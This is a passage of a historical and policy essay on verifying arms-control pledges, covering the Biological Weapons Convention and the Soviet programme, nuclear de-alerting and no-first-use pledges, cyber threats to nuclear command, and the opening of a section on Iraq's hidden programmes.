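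Governments could try to ban preparations at nuclear test sites, as the 1972 treaty did with radars. France dismantled its Pacific test site after its last explosion in 1996. If every nuclear power closed its sites and agreed to dig no new test tunnels, a satellite photograph of fresh digging at Lop Nur or Novaya Zemlya would be evidence of a violation, whatever the tunnel was for. But the United States, Russia and China all use their old sites for experiments that help maintain their warheads without nuclear tests, so the ban would end permitted work that none of them seems willing to give up.

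## Biological weapons, where permitted and forbidden work look alike, 1972–2026

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans a purpose rather than a type of facility. The United States and the Soviet Union could ban early-warning radars deep inside their territory that year because both expected to manage without them, but governments could not ban biological laboratories, because medicine depends on them. The convention's members promise never to make, keep or acquire germs and toxins in kinds or quantities that they do not need for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same laboratory work can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what the government wants the organism for.

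The wording about quantities is hard to use as a test because the convention gives no figures, and a government can claim that it needs more for vaccine research. A second clause bans weapons and equipment designed to spread germs for hostile purposes. Those have no medical use, so finding even one would be strong evidence of a violation. But a government could put off making them until late in a programme and keep them in an ordinary ammunition depot.

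The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself.

### What Groupé expected inspectors to see

The microbiologist Vincent Groupé had examined the problem for the 1958 Columbia study. According to Melman's summary of his paper, research on germ weapons used much the same methods, equipment and people as medical research, so inspectors could not identify a weapons laboratory from its main equipment. Groupé was more hopeful about detecting the later stages, because large-scale production would need special facilities for handling dangerous organisms safely and large incinerators or sterilisers for the waste. Field tests would need big guarded areas and unusual precautions to keep people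 out.

He also warned that sampling could clear a guilty laboratory. Inspectors who didn't know the conditions a particular strain needed would fail to grow it and conclude it wasn't there. Genetic tests have since solved much of that problem, but they make sampling more intrusive because the same sample can reveal a company's commercial strains.

Groupé's signs of production and testing would have been more useful under the total disarmament Melman had in mind. The convention allows vaccine factories, which also handle dangerous organisms in bulk and sterilise their waste. It also allows defensive research, for which an army may want to test its germ detectors on a closed range.

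### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary governments, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history and expanded it after signing. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medicines, alongside the defence ministry's older laboratories. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's first deputy director, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. The organisation did make some medicines, so its cover story was partly true.

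The programme employed more people at once than Melman's secret missile force, yet no senior insider told the West about it for about fifteen years. Compartmentation probably explains much of this, and some of those who knew the army was funding the work thought it was defensive. If 600 employees, or one in a hundred, understood the real purpose and each had a 0.01% chance of telling a foreign government in any year, the chance of at least one report over fifteen years would be about 59%.

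American analysts saw some of the infrastructure early. In September 1975, six months after the convention came into force, the Boston Globe reported that satellites had photographed suspected germ-weapon plants with tall incinerator chimneys and refrigerated storage bunkers. Groupé had suggested looking for similar features. The analysts had also suspected for years that the Soviet army tested germ weapons on a remote island in the Aral Sea.

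Vaccine plants have incinerators and cold stores, just as weapons plants do. A country that had made germ weapons before 1975 would still have had many of the buildings even if it had stopped. Fences and guards might have suggested a weapons programme in an open country such as Denmark, but the Soviet Union closed whole cities to foreigners, so secrecy there had a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Soviet troops trained in protective suits, which was consistent with either attack or defence. Only evidence of plans might have shown the purpose of the sites and the training, and Western governments had very little of it.

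In a January 1984 report on Soviet treaty violations, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological programme. He was right, but outsiders had good reason to hesitate, and the charge was easier to dismiss, because an earlier US accusation appeared to be false. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Laos and Cambodia. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues concluded that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings. The US government has never withdrawn the 1981 accusation, though few independent scientists accept it.

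### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and repeated the claim when the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980.

The Soviet explanation that the victims had eaten infected meat was reasonable, because anthrax occurred naturally in livestock in the region and people do die from eating infected animals. To test it, an outsider needed to know whether the victims had eaten the bacteria or breathed them in, and where they had been at the time. The Soviet authorities controlled that information, and the KGB took away hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation to scientists in the United States, and Meselson found it plausible.

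He changed his mind after going to Sverdlovsk. In 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed survivors and victims' families, and worked out where those infected had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from a military laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, acknowledged that the military was responsible.

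Even if Western governments had known in 1980 that the Soviet army worked with anthrax, had let some escape, and had lied about it, they would not have had proof of an offensive programme. Those facts, particularly the lie, make such a programme much more likely. But a laboratory that develops defences against anthrax also needs anthrax, and a government might lie about an embarrassing accident there too.

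### Defectors and visits

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could explain what the work was for, which satellite photographs could not show. By the usual account, the programme he described was about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in 1990. The Soviet government denied having an offensive programme but agreed to visits.

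American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Their hosts said the work was defensive and kept them out of some rooms. The visitors saw more capacity than they thought defence required, and test chambers that were hard to reconcile with making vaccines. At an institute in Siberia, a junior employee told David Kelly, one of the British experts, that the staff worked with smallpox virus, but senior managers denied it.

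That remark may have been more useful evidence than everything the visitors saw. Under an international arrangement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, were supposed to keep the virus. The Siberian institute should not have had it at all, so nobody had to infer why the institute wanted it. Restricting an organism to named laboratories works much like the rule on where radars could stand, but it is practical only for an organism that hardly anyone needs.

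A Soviet delegation that included Alibek visited four American sites in December 1991. He concluded from the abandoned and converted buildings he saw that the United States had no offensive programme. By his account, officials in Moscow wanted a report accusing the Americans anyway. He left for the United States the following year.

Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's military and non-military facilities. The non-military visits went ahead in 1993 and 1994, but the three governments could not agree on terms for the military ones, and the Russian army's main biological laboratories stayed closed. The State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme. In October 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of a large expansion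 at one of those laboratories, at Sergiyev Posad near Moscow. Some of the new buildings had features typical of laboratories for highly dangerous germs. Russia says the site's work is defensive, and photographs of the outside can't settle whether it is, just as they couldn't in 1975.

### The 21 measures of VEREX

In September 1991, with the Soviet programme still officially non-existent, the convention's members set up a group of government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993. It examined 21 possible measures:

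| Where | Kind of measure | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Gathering information | Surveillance of publications; surveillance of legislation; data on transfers, transfer requests and production; sharing information among states; exchange visits |
| Off-site | Data exchange | Declarations |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Surveillance by satellite; by aircraft; from the ground |
| Off-site | Inspection from outside | Sampling and identification; observation; auditing |
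| On-site | Visits | Exchange visits under international arrangements |
| On-site | Inspection | Interviewing; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling and identification; medical examination |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | By instruments; by personnel |

The experts judged each measure by the amount and quality of information it would provide, and by whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work and resolve doubts about compliance. They also considered the equipment and staff it would need, its financial, legal and safety implications, and the harm it might do to research, industry and commercial secrets.

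They concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, but that some combinations would do better, such as checking declarations against satellite images and visual inspection. In their September 1993 report, they claimed only that measures, even in combination, could be useful "to varying degrees in enhancing confidence".

Biopreparat suggests how the combinations might have worked. An institute with a well-prepared civilian cover would have published harmless papers, declared itself a vaccine laboratory and looked like one from the air. Because all three findings would have come from the same cover story, together they would have been little stronger as evidence than any one alone. On-site interviews would have been more independent, since a government can prepare its directors' answers more easily than those of every technician. Medical examinations might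 have helped for a similar reason. They could have shown that staff had been vaccinated against a disease they had no declared reason to study, which would have required an explanation.

None of the 21 measures deals specifically with military plans, budgets or exercises, where a hostile purpose would be most likely to show. Interviews or audits might have touched on them, but the experts' task was scientific and technical, and few governments would have wanted foreign auditors in their defence ministries.

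### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the members asked a new group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and the group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. The chairman's 210-page draft of March 2001 proposed an international organisation that would collect declarations, visit declared facilities and investigate suspicious ones. In July the Bush administration rejected both the draft and the approach behind it.

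The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the proposed protocol would not make the Biological Weapons Convention verifiable and would do little to deter cheating. A government that wanted germ weapons could make them at an undeclared site or pass off the work as vaccine production. An inspection that found nothing might then create false confidence. Inspectors would also visit honest countries with large biotechnology industries, above all the United States, and might learn trade secrets or discover weaknesses in American defences against germ weapons.

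Meselson was among the many specialists who criticised the decision. Critics replied to Mahley that a protocol could deter cheats without proving compliance, especially if it drew information from several sources, as UNIDIR and VERTIC argue of verification in general. A cheat would also have to build a separate hidden site or keep up a cover story through repeated visits, and either would cost money and involve more people. Britain had held practice inspections at some of its own plants in the 1990s and reported that inspectors could do their work without exposing trade secrets.

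The two sides probably had different kinds of cheater in mind. Suppose there are 5,000 declared laboratories and plants worldwide, inspectors visit 100 of them at random each year, and they recognise a weapons site one time in five. Each weapons site then has a 0.4% chance of exposure per year. A country with five such sites runs a 2% risk of exposure each year and an 18% risk over ten years, which a determined government might accept. For a country with forty sites, roughly the size of Biopreparat's network, the risk is 15% in the first year and 80% over ten. These figures assume that all the weapons sites are on the declared list, because random visits would never reach an undeclared one.

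The US Defense Department already had some evidence about small sites. In a secret project called Bacchus, it had a team build a small germ plant in Nevada with ordinary commercial equipment, to learn whether the purchases or the plant itself would reveal the work. The team made only harmless organisms. The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001 and reported that the purchases had attracted no attention, which supports Mahley's point about detection. But Washington had not declared the plant to the other members, and a foreign inspector who found it would have had trouble telling it from a violation. American secrecy about such work was therefore one obstacle to verification.

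### Voluntary reports

After 2001 the members relied mainly on the annual reports they had exchanged since 1987, which cover laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine production and defensive research. Reporting is voluntary in practice, and nobody checks the contents. The Soviet Union filed such reports in the late 1980s, when its weapons programme was at its largest.

According to SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), 136 of the 189 members have filed at least one report since 2020. Only 60 filed every year, and 35 had never filed by mid-2025. SIPRI attributes the gaps mostly to staff shortages and a lack of administrative continuity, so a missing report is poor evidence that a country is hiding something.

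The lack of inspectors can hurt honest governments too. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The laboratories existed, some held dangerous organisms, and the United States had paid for improvements to them, which it described as public-health work. Russia proposed a Security Council investigation under the convention, and only China voted with it. The proposal failed, but Ukraine had no established inspectorate that it could invite to examine the laboratories and clear its name.

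### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The remark caused some surprise because the United States had opposed or avoided verification talks for most of the previous quarter-century. Several specialists, including Fluegel (2025) at the Carnegie Endowment, outlined ways AI might help with verification.

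The government published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a 29-year veteran of the convention's meetings, reports that when members met in Geneva in December 2025 to discuss verification, the American delegation held a lunchtime event instead of submitting a working paper. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who accused China of a nuclear test two months later, suggested using AI to help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for DNA. He did not mention verification until the last paragraph of his remarks, and did not connect it with AI. According to the post, when someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would know that such a system worked,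 the speakers avoided the question.

Some of the uses are sensible. SIPRI describes how a language model could turn scanned reports into comparable data and flag laboratories that are listed one year but missing the next. SIPRI sees this as help for the officials who prepare the reports, and they would still check the results. Similar tools could look for signs of forgery in export applications, which might expose a programme that buys its equipment abroad. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, by Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), likewise treats AI as an aid to analysts and not a replacement for human judgement on compliance.

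Faster analysis does not change what the evidence can prove. If a vaccine institute and a weapons institute publish the same papers, buy the same supplies and look the same in overhead images, software cannot use that evidence to tell them apart. It might detect faint differences that people have missed, but it would need to be trained on examples of both, and only a handful of weapons programmes have been confirmed, most of them decades old. A government accused on the basis of such a system would also want to know who built it and what data it used.

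### The working group

The convention's members had taken up verification again before Trump spoke. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group, which decides by consensus, failed to finish its report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after a day.

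The draft report would create a further group, open to all members, to develop verification measures. One disagreement is over whether those measures could be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, records that in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally binding", while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to everyone. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors in earlier sessions. By the end of the August session, delegates had settled almost all of what the new group would discuss and had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the whole report. Export controls on biological materials and technology remained among the hardest issues, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

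The last session is set for 7 to 11 December 2026. The agreed passages don't bind anyone unless the members accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. If the members accept the report, they will agree to start working out what verification might consist of, 33 years after VEREX delivered its list.

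## Pledges about how weapons are used: first use, launch on warning and cyber attack, 1982–2026

Some nuclear pledges forbid only a way of acting, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention forbids an object that an inspector might one day find. A government that promises no first use can keep its whole arsenal, provided it never uses nuclear weapons first. A government that gives up launch on warning promises not to retaliate while enemy missiles are still in the air. A government that promises not to attack another country's nuclear command network can still employ hackers. By the time anyone sees such a pledge broken, it is too late for verification to help, so the evidence has to come earlier, from plans, crews, command systems and exercises.

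### What Blair wanted others to see

The proposal in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) seems to come closest to a scheme for monitoring all of these. Bruce Blair had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and helped found Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. The proposal called for a treaty against first use and took China's forces as the model. Members would keep most warheads in storage and the rest at low readiness, under tight central command. They would remove launch on warning and attacks on enemy nuclear forces from their planning, targeting, training and exercises. They would also exchange data and let other countries watch "certain training and exercises", if necessary through on-site inspections.

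The scheme explicitly covers planning and personnel training, and its storage rules cover infrastructure. It barely addresses staffing, and it doesn't specify which exercises foreigners would attend or what would stop a government from holding other exercises in secret. No government has adopted it. China had offered the other nuclear powers a treaty against first use in the early 1990s, and they turned it down. Russia and China promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, but without inspections.

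Drills can mislead an observer about war plans. Blair (2020) recalls in *Loose cannons* that he practised launch on warning so often that he and his crewmate knew the procedure by heart. He seldom practised a first strike, although American war plans always contained one. A Soviet observer in his simulator would have correctly concluded that the United States was prepared to launch on warning, but would probably have missed that it also had plans for first use.

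If one drill in fifty rehearses a first strike, an observer who attends twenty drills chosen at random has a 33% chance of seeing a first-strike rehearsal. If the host chooses the drills, the chance is close to zero.

A crew rehearsing a first strike does much the same things as one rehearsing retaliation. It checks the codes, enters the number of a war plan and turns the keys. According to Blair, launch orders used to carry a label for a pre-emptive strike, so an observer who could read the order would have known the difference. But a government that showed foreigners its launch orders would disclose some of its best-kept secrets. Staff exercises would reveal more than crew drills because their scripts show who fires first, but governments guard those scripts too.

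### The Soviet pledge of 1982

On 15 June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, in an exercise that Western analysts called the "seven-hour nuclear war", Soviet forces fired land-based and submarine missiles, missile interceptors and an anti-satellite weapon within a few hours. Foreign radars and satellites could track the launches, but these would have looked the same whether the exercise scenario began with a NATO strike or a Soviet one.

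In July the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that the pledge would affect the training of troops and staffs, who would work harder on keeping a conventional war from turning nuclear. Such a change would be an indirect sign that the Soviet Union meant to keep the pledge, and outsiders had some evidence for his claim. The Soviet army was improving its tanks, aircraft and conventional artillery, and a country that expected to win without nuclear weapons had good reason not to use them first. But it also kept large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons for a war in Europe. NATO governments mostly dismissed the pledge as propaganda.

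The best evidence came from the East German army's files, which West German officials took over after unification in 1990. Researchers who studied the files, including the historian Beatrice Heuser, reported that Warsaw Pact exercises had continued to rehearse early nuclear strikes after 1982, sometimes before NATO had used a nuclear weapon. The pledge seems to have made little difference to the exercise scripts for several years.

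Even these files don't quite prove that the pledge was false. They are mostly exercise papers, since Moscow kept the actual war plans, and armies rehearse operations that their governments would prefer to avoid. Retired Soviet officers told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the General Staff had hoped to keep a war conventional. But an outsider who had the exercise scripts in 1983 would have had much better grounds for doubting the pledge than one who had only satellite photographs of the same exercises.

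Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) took this as a sign that Moscow was relying more on nuclear weapons, at least in its rhetoric.

Under a programme called RYAN, which began in 1981, Soviet intelligence officers abroad looked for indirect signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Those in London had to count lit windows at government buildings in the evening, check whether blood banks were buying more blood, and watch the movements of senior officials. A catalogue from 1984 listed almost 300 such signs.

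The programme was prone to false alarms. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. Chatham House, a London research institute, treats the episode as a lesson in how leaders misread exercises held at tense moments. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that headquarters wanted alarming signs, so his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in. The reports were therefore not independent evidence, however many signs the catalogue listed, because the same expectation in Moscow lay behind all of them.

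### How long a stand-down takes to undo

Under launch on warning, by Blair's account, the president would have roughly six minutes to choose a response. An American satellite would detect a Russian missile within about a minute of launch, and the president would hear the options about nine minutes later. Once ordered, missile crews could fire within a minute or two, before the Russian warheads arrived about half an hour after launch. In the two most frightening false alarms of the Cold War, warning crews needed eight minutes to decide that there was no attack, five more than the rules allowed, and they lost their jobs.

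Taking weapons off alert, or de-alerting, would give everyone longer. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, compared several ways of doing it:

| Change | Time needed to reverse it | How well the other side could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove prompt launch and massive attacks from war plans; remove targets from missiles in a way that matters operationally | Many hours to restore the targets, many days to restore the procedures | Poorly |
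| Flip a switch in each Minuteman silo that cuts the missile off from launch signals; send submarines out without an electronic part their launch tubes need | About 24 hours for most of the force | Modestly, with confidence growing over time |
| Move warheads off their missiles into neighbouring silos or submarine tubes | Days to weeks | Well |
| Move warheads to depots on land | Weeks to months | Most easily, but the count must be exact |

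An inspection shows a missile's condition at the time of the visit, but it is not reliable evidence of that condition once the owner has had time to change it. If 200 of America's 400 Minuteman missiles had gone back on alert, inspectors who opened five silos at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. If putting a missile back on alert takes 24 hours, inspectors have to repeat this every day, which means 1,825 silo checks a year. If it takes two weeks, 130 checks a year are enough. By comparison, New START allowed 18 inspections a year.

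The changes that are easiest to verify also make verification more important. A few undeclared weapons would change very little while both sides still have hundreds ready, but if both countries locked all their warheads in a few depots, a handful of hidden weapons could destroy the other side's entire arsenal. Blair therefore wanted an exact count of warheads before anyone completed that step. He also wanted all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to take part.

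Crew drills might be a slower-changing indicator than switches. If launch crews and warning staff stopped rehearsing launch on warning for several years, they would lose some of their speed, and a government could not restore it quickly. Blair and colleagues wanted the United States and Russia to remove the option from exercises and training as well as from operations. But crews who train to fire after an attack keep most of the same skills, because they still have to authenticate an order and turn the keys. The loss of practice would mostly affect the people who judge the warning and brief the president, and they rehearse in rooms that foreign observers have no prospect of entering.

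Under New START, inspectors examined missiles on submarines in port. A critic in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, therefore overstated the problem in arguing that verification was impossible because no country would let inspectors into launch centres or missile submarines. But inspectors had no access to submarines on patrol, which carry the weapons that matter most for a promise about alert levels.

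*Dealerting reconsidered* (2005), a post on the Russian analyst Pavel Podvig's website about his country's nuclear forces, argues instead that governments should avoid making de-alerting verifiable "at all cost", because de-alerting is not disarmament. There is some logic to this. A rival who can use a sensor to confirm that a missile is off alert also knows that it can't fire for another day. If he can't tell which missiles are ready, he has less reason to attack before the others are.

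The Obama administration had a similar worry about re-alerting. In its 2010 nuclear policy review, quoted in NTI's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, it kept the existing alert levels partly because an enemy might attack before American forces had returned to readiness. Hans Kristensen and Matthew McKinzie, in UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), considered this objection a straw man. Both countries already planned to rush extra weapons to readiness in a crisis, and Kristensen and McKinzie preferred a race that took three months to one that took three hours.

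Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, correctly argued that a country could give up launch on warning by itself, without an agreement, verification or any change to its weapons. Doing so would make an accidental war less likely even if nobody believed the announcement. But the country would still be exposed to its rival's false alarms, and it would not be able to tell whether the rival had done the same.

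In 2015 a Global Zero commission under James Cartwright, a retired American general, proposed that the United States and Russia end launch on warning at once, take 20% of their nuclear forces off high alert within a year and take the rest off within ten years, according to Global Zero's *De-Alerting*. SecurityWeek reported that the commission also wanted a delay of 24 to 72 hours before any launch and a binding agreement with verification. The two countries did not take up the timetable. The De-alerting Group's *Taking action on de-alerting at the 2015 Review Conference* (2015) records that six countries, including Sweden and Nigeria, had been asking for practical steps on de-alerting since 2007.

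### Missiles aimed at the sea

The United States and Russia did agree on a measure that nobody could verify. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. The National Academy of Sciences describes this as a precaution against the consequences of an accidental launch. In 2015 the US government still reported that all its land-based and submarine missiles had targets in the open ocean, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

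American missiles store their targets as computer files. During a launch, the crew enters the number of a war plan, and each missile loads the matching target and flight path. Blair (2007) put the time for the whole launch procedure, including this step, at one to two minutes. Aiming a missile back at Russia therefore adds no delay, because the crew has to select a war plan anyway.

If a country promises not to aim its missiles at another, nothing observable outside the silo shows whether it has kept the promise. Any external observation is equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1. President Clinton often told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, but he had no way of knowing this.

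The pledge still had some value because a missile launched by accident might land in the sea instead of on a city. But a country gets that benefit only if its rival keeps the pledge, and it has to trust that the rival does. Under Blair's more serious version, restoring the targets would take many hours, but he conceded that compliance would be little easier to verify.

### Reading China's nuclear forces

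Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. For decades its forces seemed to fit that promise, because it had few warheads and stored most of them separately from its missiles. In 2018 Blair and colleagues called China's commitment "quite evident" and estimated its stockpile at no more than 280 warheads.

In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found three fields of new silos in northern and western China, with room for roughly 320 missiles. The US Defense Department's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and was on course for more than 1,000 by 2030. It said China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos and was working on an "early-warning counterstrike", in which satellites and radars would detect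 an attack and China would fire before the warheads landed. In November 2025, a Chinese government paper on arms control had repeated the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Each part of this evidence fits at least two accounts of what China intends:

| Evidence | If the promise is sincere | If China wants to be able to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| Most warheads in storage | China expects to absorb an attack and then respond | A country that strikes first picks the moment, so it can bring the warheads out beforehand |
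| Exercises in which missile units shelter from a nuclear attack and then fire | They rehearse retaliation | The firing drill is the same whoever began the war |
| Several long-range missiles fired in quick succession in December 2024, according to the Pentagon | Silo missiles must leave quickly once an attack is on its way | A first strike also needs many missiles at once |
| New silos | An attacker must hit hundreds more targets, some perhaps empty | Missiles in fixed silos are most useful to whoever fires early |
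| Satellites and radars for early warning | China no longer trusts its missiles to survive an American strike | China can fight a nuclear war at higher readiness after starting it |

Written plans haven't settled the matter either. A 2004 Chinese military textbook on missile operations, which later reached foreign scholars, describes only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterattack. But it also discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if a stronger enemy uses conventional weapons against targets such as nuclear power stations or large dams. Some readers see that passage as a planned exception to the no-first-use promise, and others as advice on frightening an enemy without meaning to carry out the threat.

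The silos are weaker evidence that China wants a first-strike option than their number suggests. Suppose 60% of governments that were sincere and shared China's fears of American missiles would build them, as would 80% of governments that wanted a first-strike option. An observer who began at 50% should then put the probability that China wants that option at 57%. Where China keeps its warheads is better evidence. If it began to keep most of them on its missiles, it would give up the delay that made a sudden first strike difficult. Even that would be ambiguous, because a country that plans to launch on warning also needs its warheads on its missiles.

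Early warning also means that China could break its no-first-use pledge by mistake. If it fired after detecting a real attack, it could say that it had kept the pledge because the enemy launched first. But a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war while sincerely believing that it was retaliating. Even a verifier who was certain of China's intentions would therefore need to know how reliable its sensors were.

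An American pledge would face the same problem. In *Proportionate Deterrence*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Perkovich and Vaddi (2021) argued that Russia and China would not rely on an American promise of no first use unless the United States removed or greatly reduced the forces they believe it would use in a surprise attack. Those forces include conventional missiles and missile defences, which the United States wants for other reasons.

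### Cyber attacks on nuclear command

Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) describes nuclear command as an increasingly digital network that links weapons and warning satellites to political leaders and commanders. A successful intrusion could blind a government or make it believe an attack was under way. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) proposed that the United States and Russia refrain from interfering with each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has published a proposal for a wider treaty that would forbid attacks on early-warning radars, computer attacks on the infrastructure that supports nuclear command, and attacks on key personnel.

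Staffing shows very little about whether a government would keep such a promise. The US military has said publicly that its cyber force reached full strength in 2018 with 133 teams, but that number doesn't show whose networks the teams were studying. A programmer who can break into a bank or an electricity company has most of the skills needed to break into a warning system. An exercise on a replica of a Russian command network would reveal the target, but the replica would be on a closed network. A defender might also build one to learn how such attacks work.

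The most important preparations for a cyber attack take place inside the victim's own computers. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* points out that an attacker will almost certainly have to penetrate a missile system before a crisis begins. But a spy who only wants to know whether the missiles are going on alert needs much the same access. The missile treaties of the 1970s protected this kind of monitoring by satellite because it reassured both sides. An intruder who has spent a year reading messages may need only a few more lines of code to block them.

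Governments could avoid having to judge an intruder's purpose by banning all intrusion into nuclear command networks, much as the Treaty of Versailles banned the German General Staff regardless of what it was planning. A single piece of foreign code would then be a violation. The victim would still have to show whose code it was, which is difficult when attackers work through other people's computers. It would also have to explain how it found the code, which would show other attackers what its defences could detect.

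Direct inspection is hardly possible. Inspectors who searched a nuclear command network for hostile code would learn how the network is built and where it is weak, which is what an attacker most needs to know. If they searched the suspected attacker's computers instead, they would see its legitimate intelligence work, and the attacker could delete the relevant files before the inspectors arrived. Unlike a radar, which takes years to build and months to tear down, an attack program can be deleted in seconds and restored later from a copy on a memory stick.

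In its proposal, the Center answers the objection that nuclear command systems are secret and dual-use by noting that the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and several export-control arrangements already deal with dual-use goods. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Export controls track goods across borders, which customs checks can't do for stolen passwords. Inspectors under the chemical convention visit factories, whose owners can show what they make without revealing trade secrets, and the biological convention has no inspectors at all.

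Some supporters of nuclear restraint also want to keep the weapons that such a treaty would limit. Blair and colleagues estimated that conventional and cyber attacks could disable 30% to 50% of the targets in their proposed American war plan, and they recommended using cyber weapons against an enemy's command and communications early in a conflict. They meant to replace nuclear strikes with something less destructive. But if the same network carries orders to both tanks and nuclear missiles, an attack meant to cut off the tanks would look like an attempt to disable the missiles.

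Warning systems can also produce false alarms when equipment fails without an attack. Blair wrote that American officials can't guarantee that the circuits for warning and launch are free of faults, and that the Pentagon waives the requirement for such a guarantee so that the president can launch quickly. If a screen goes blank in a crisis, the cause might be an enemy or an ageing component. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) warns that building AI into warning systems and decision-making could make the danger worse.

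The statement makes each nuclear-armed country responsible for preventing mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI recommends "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government looks for weaknesses in its own nuclear systems and repairs them. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, these reviews need no negotiation or agreement. They also need no inspectors, because a repaired weakness protects the country whether or not its rivals keep their promises.

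## Inferring hidden programmes in Iraq and Iran, 1991–2026

Outsiders judged Iraq's weapons three times between 1990 and 2003, mostly from indirect evidence. They missed a large nuclear programme, then exposed a biological one, and finally reported programmes that did not exist, partly because they had missed the nuclear one.

As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. About twice a year, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for all the reactor fuel Iraq had declared. In buildings the inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope a bomb needs. One method used huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and export-control officials were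 mostly watching for parts for newer ones.

American intelligence did little better. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), often called the Robb–Silberman report, describes a November 1990 estimate that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. Analysts reached this judgement because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme, but a government can easily hide signs of such planning.

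After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept inspections anywhere. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying magnets for uranium enrichment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it.

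### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

A separate body, the UN Special Commission, checked Iraq's biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which draws on the commission's reports, Iraq maintained as late as March 1995 that its biological work had consisted of defensive research by ten people, who had produced ten papers.

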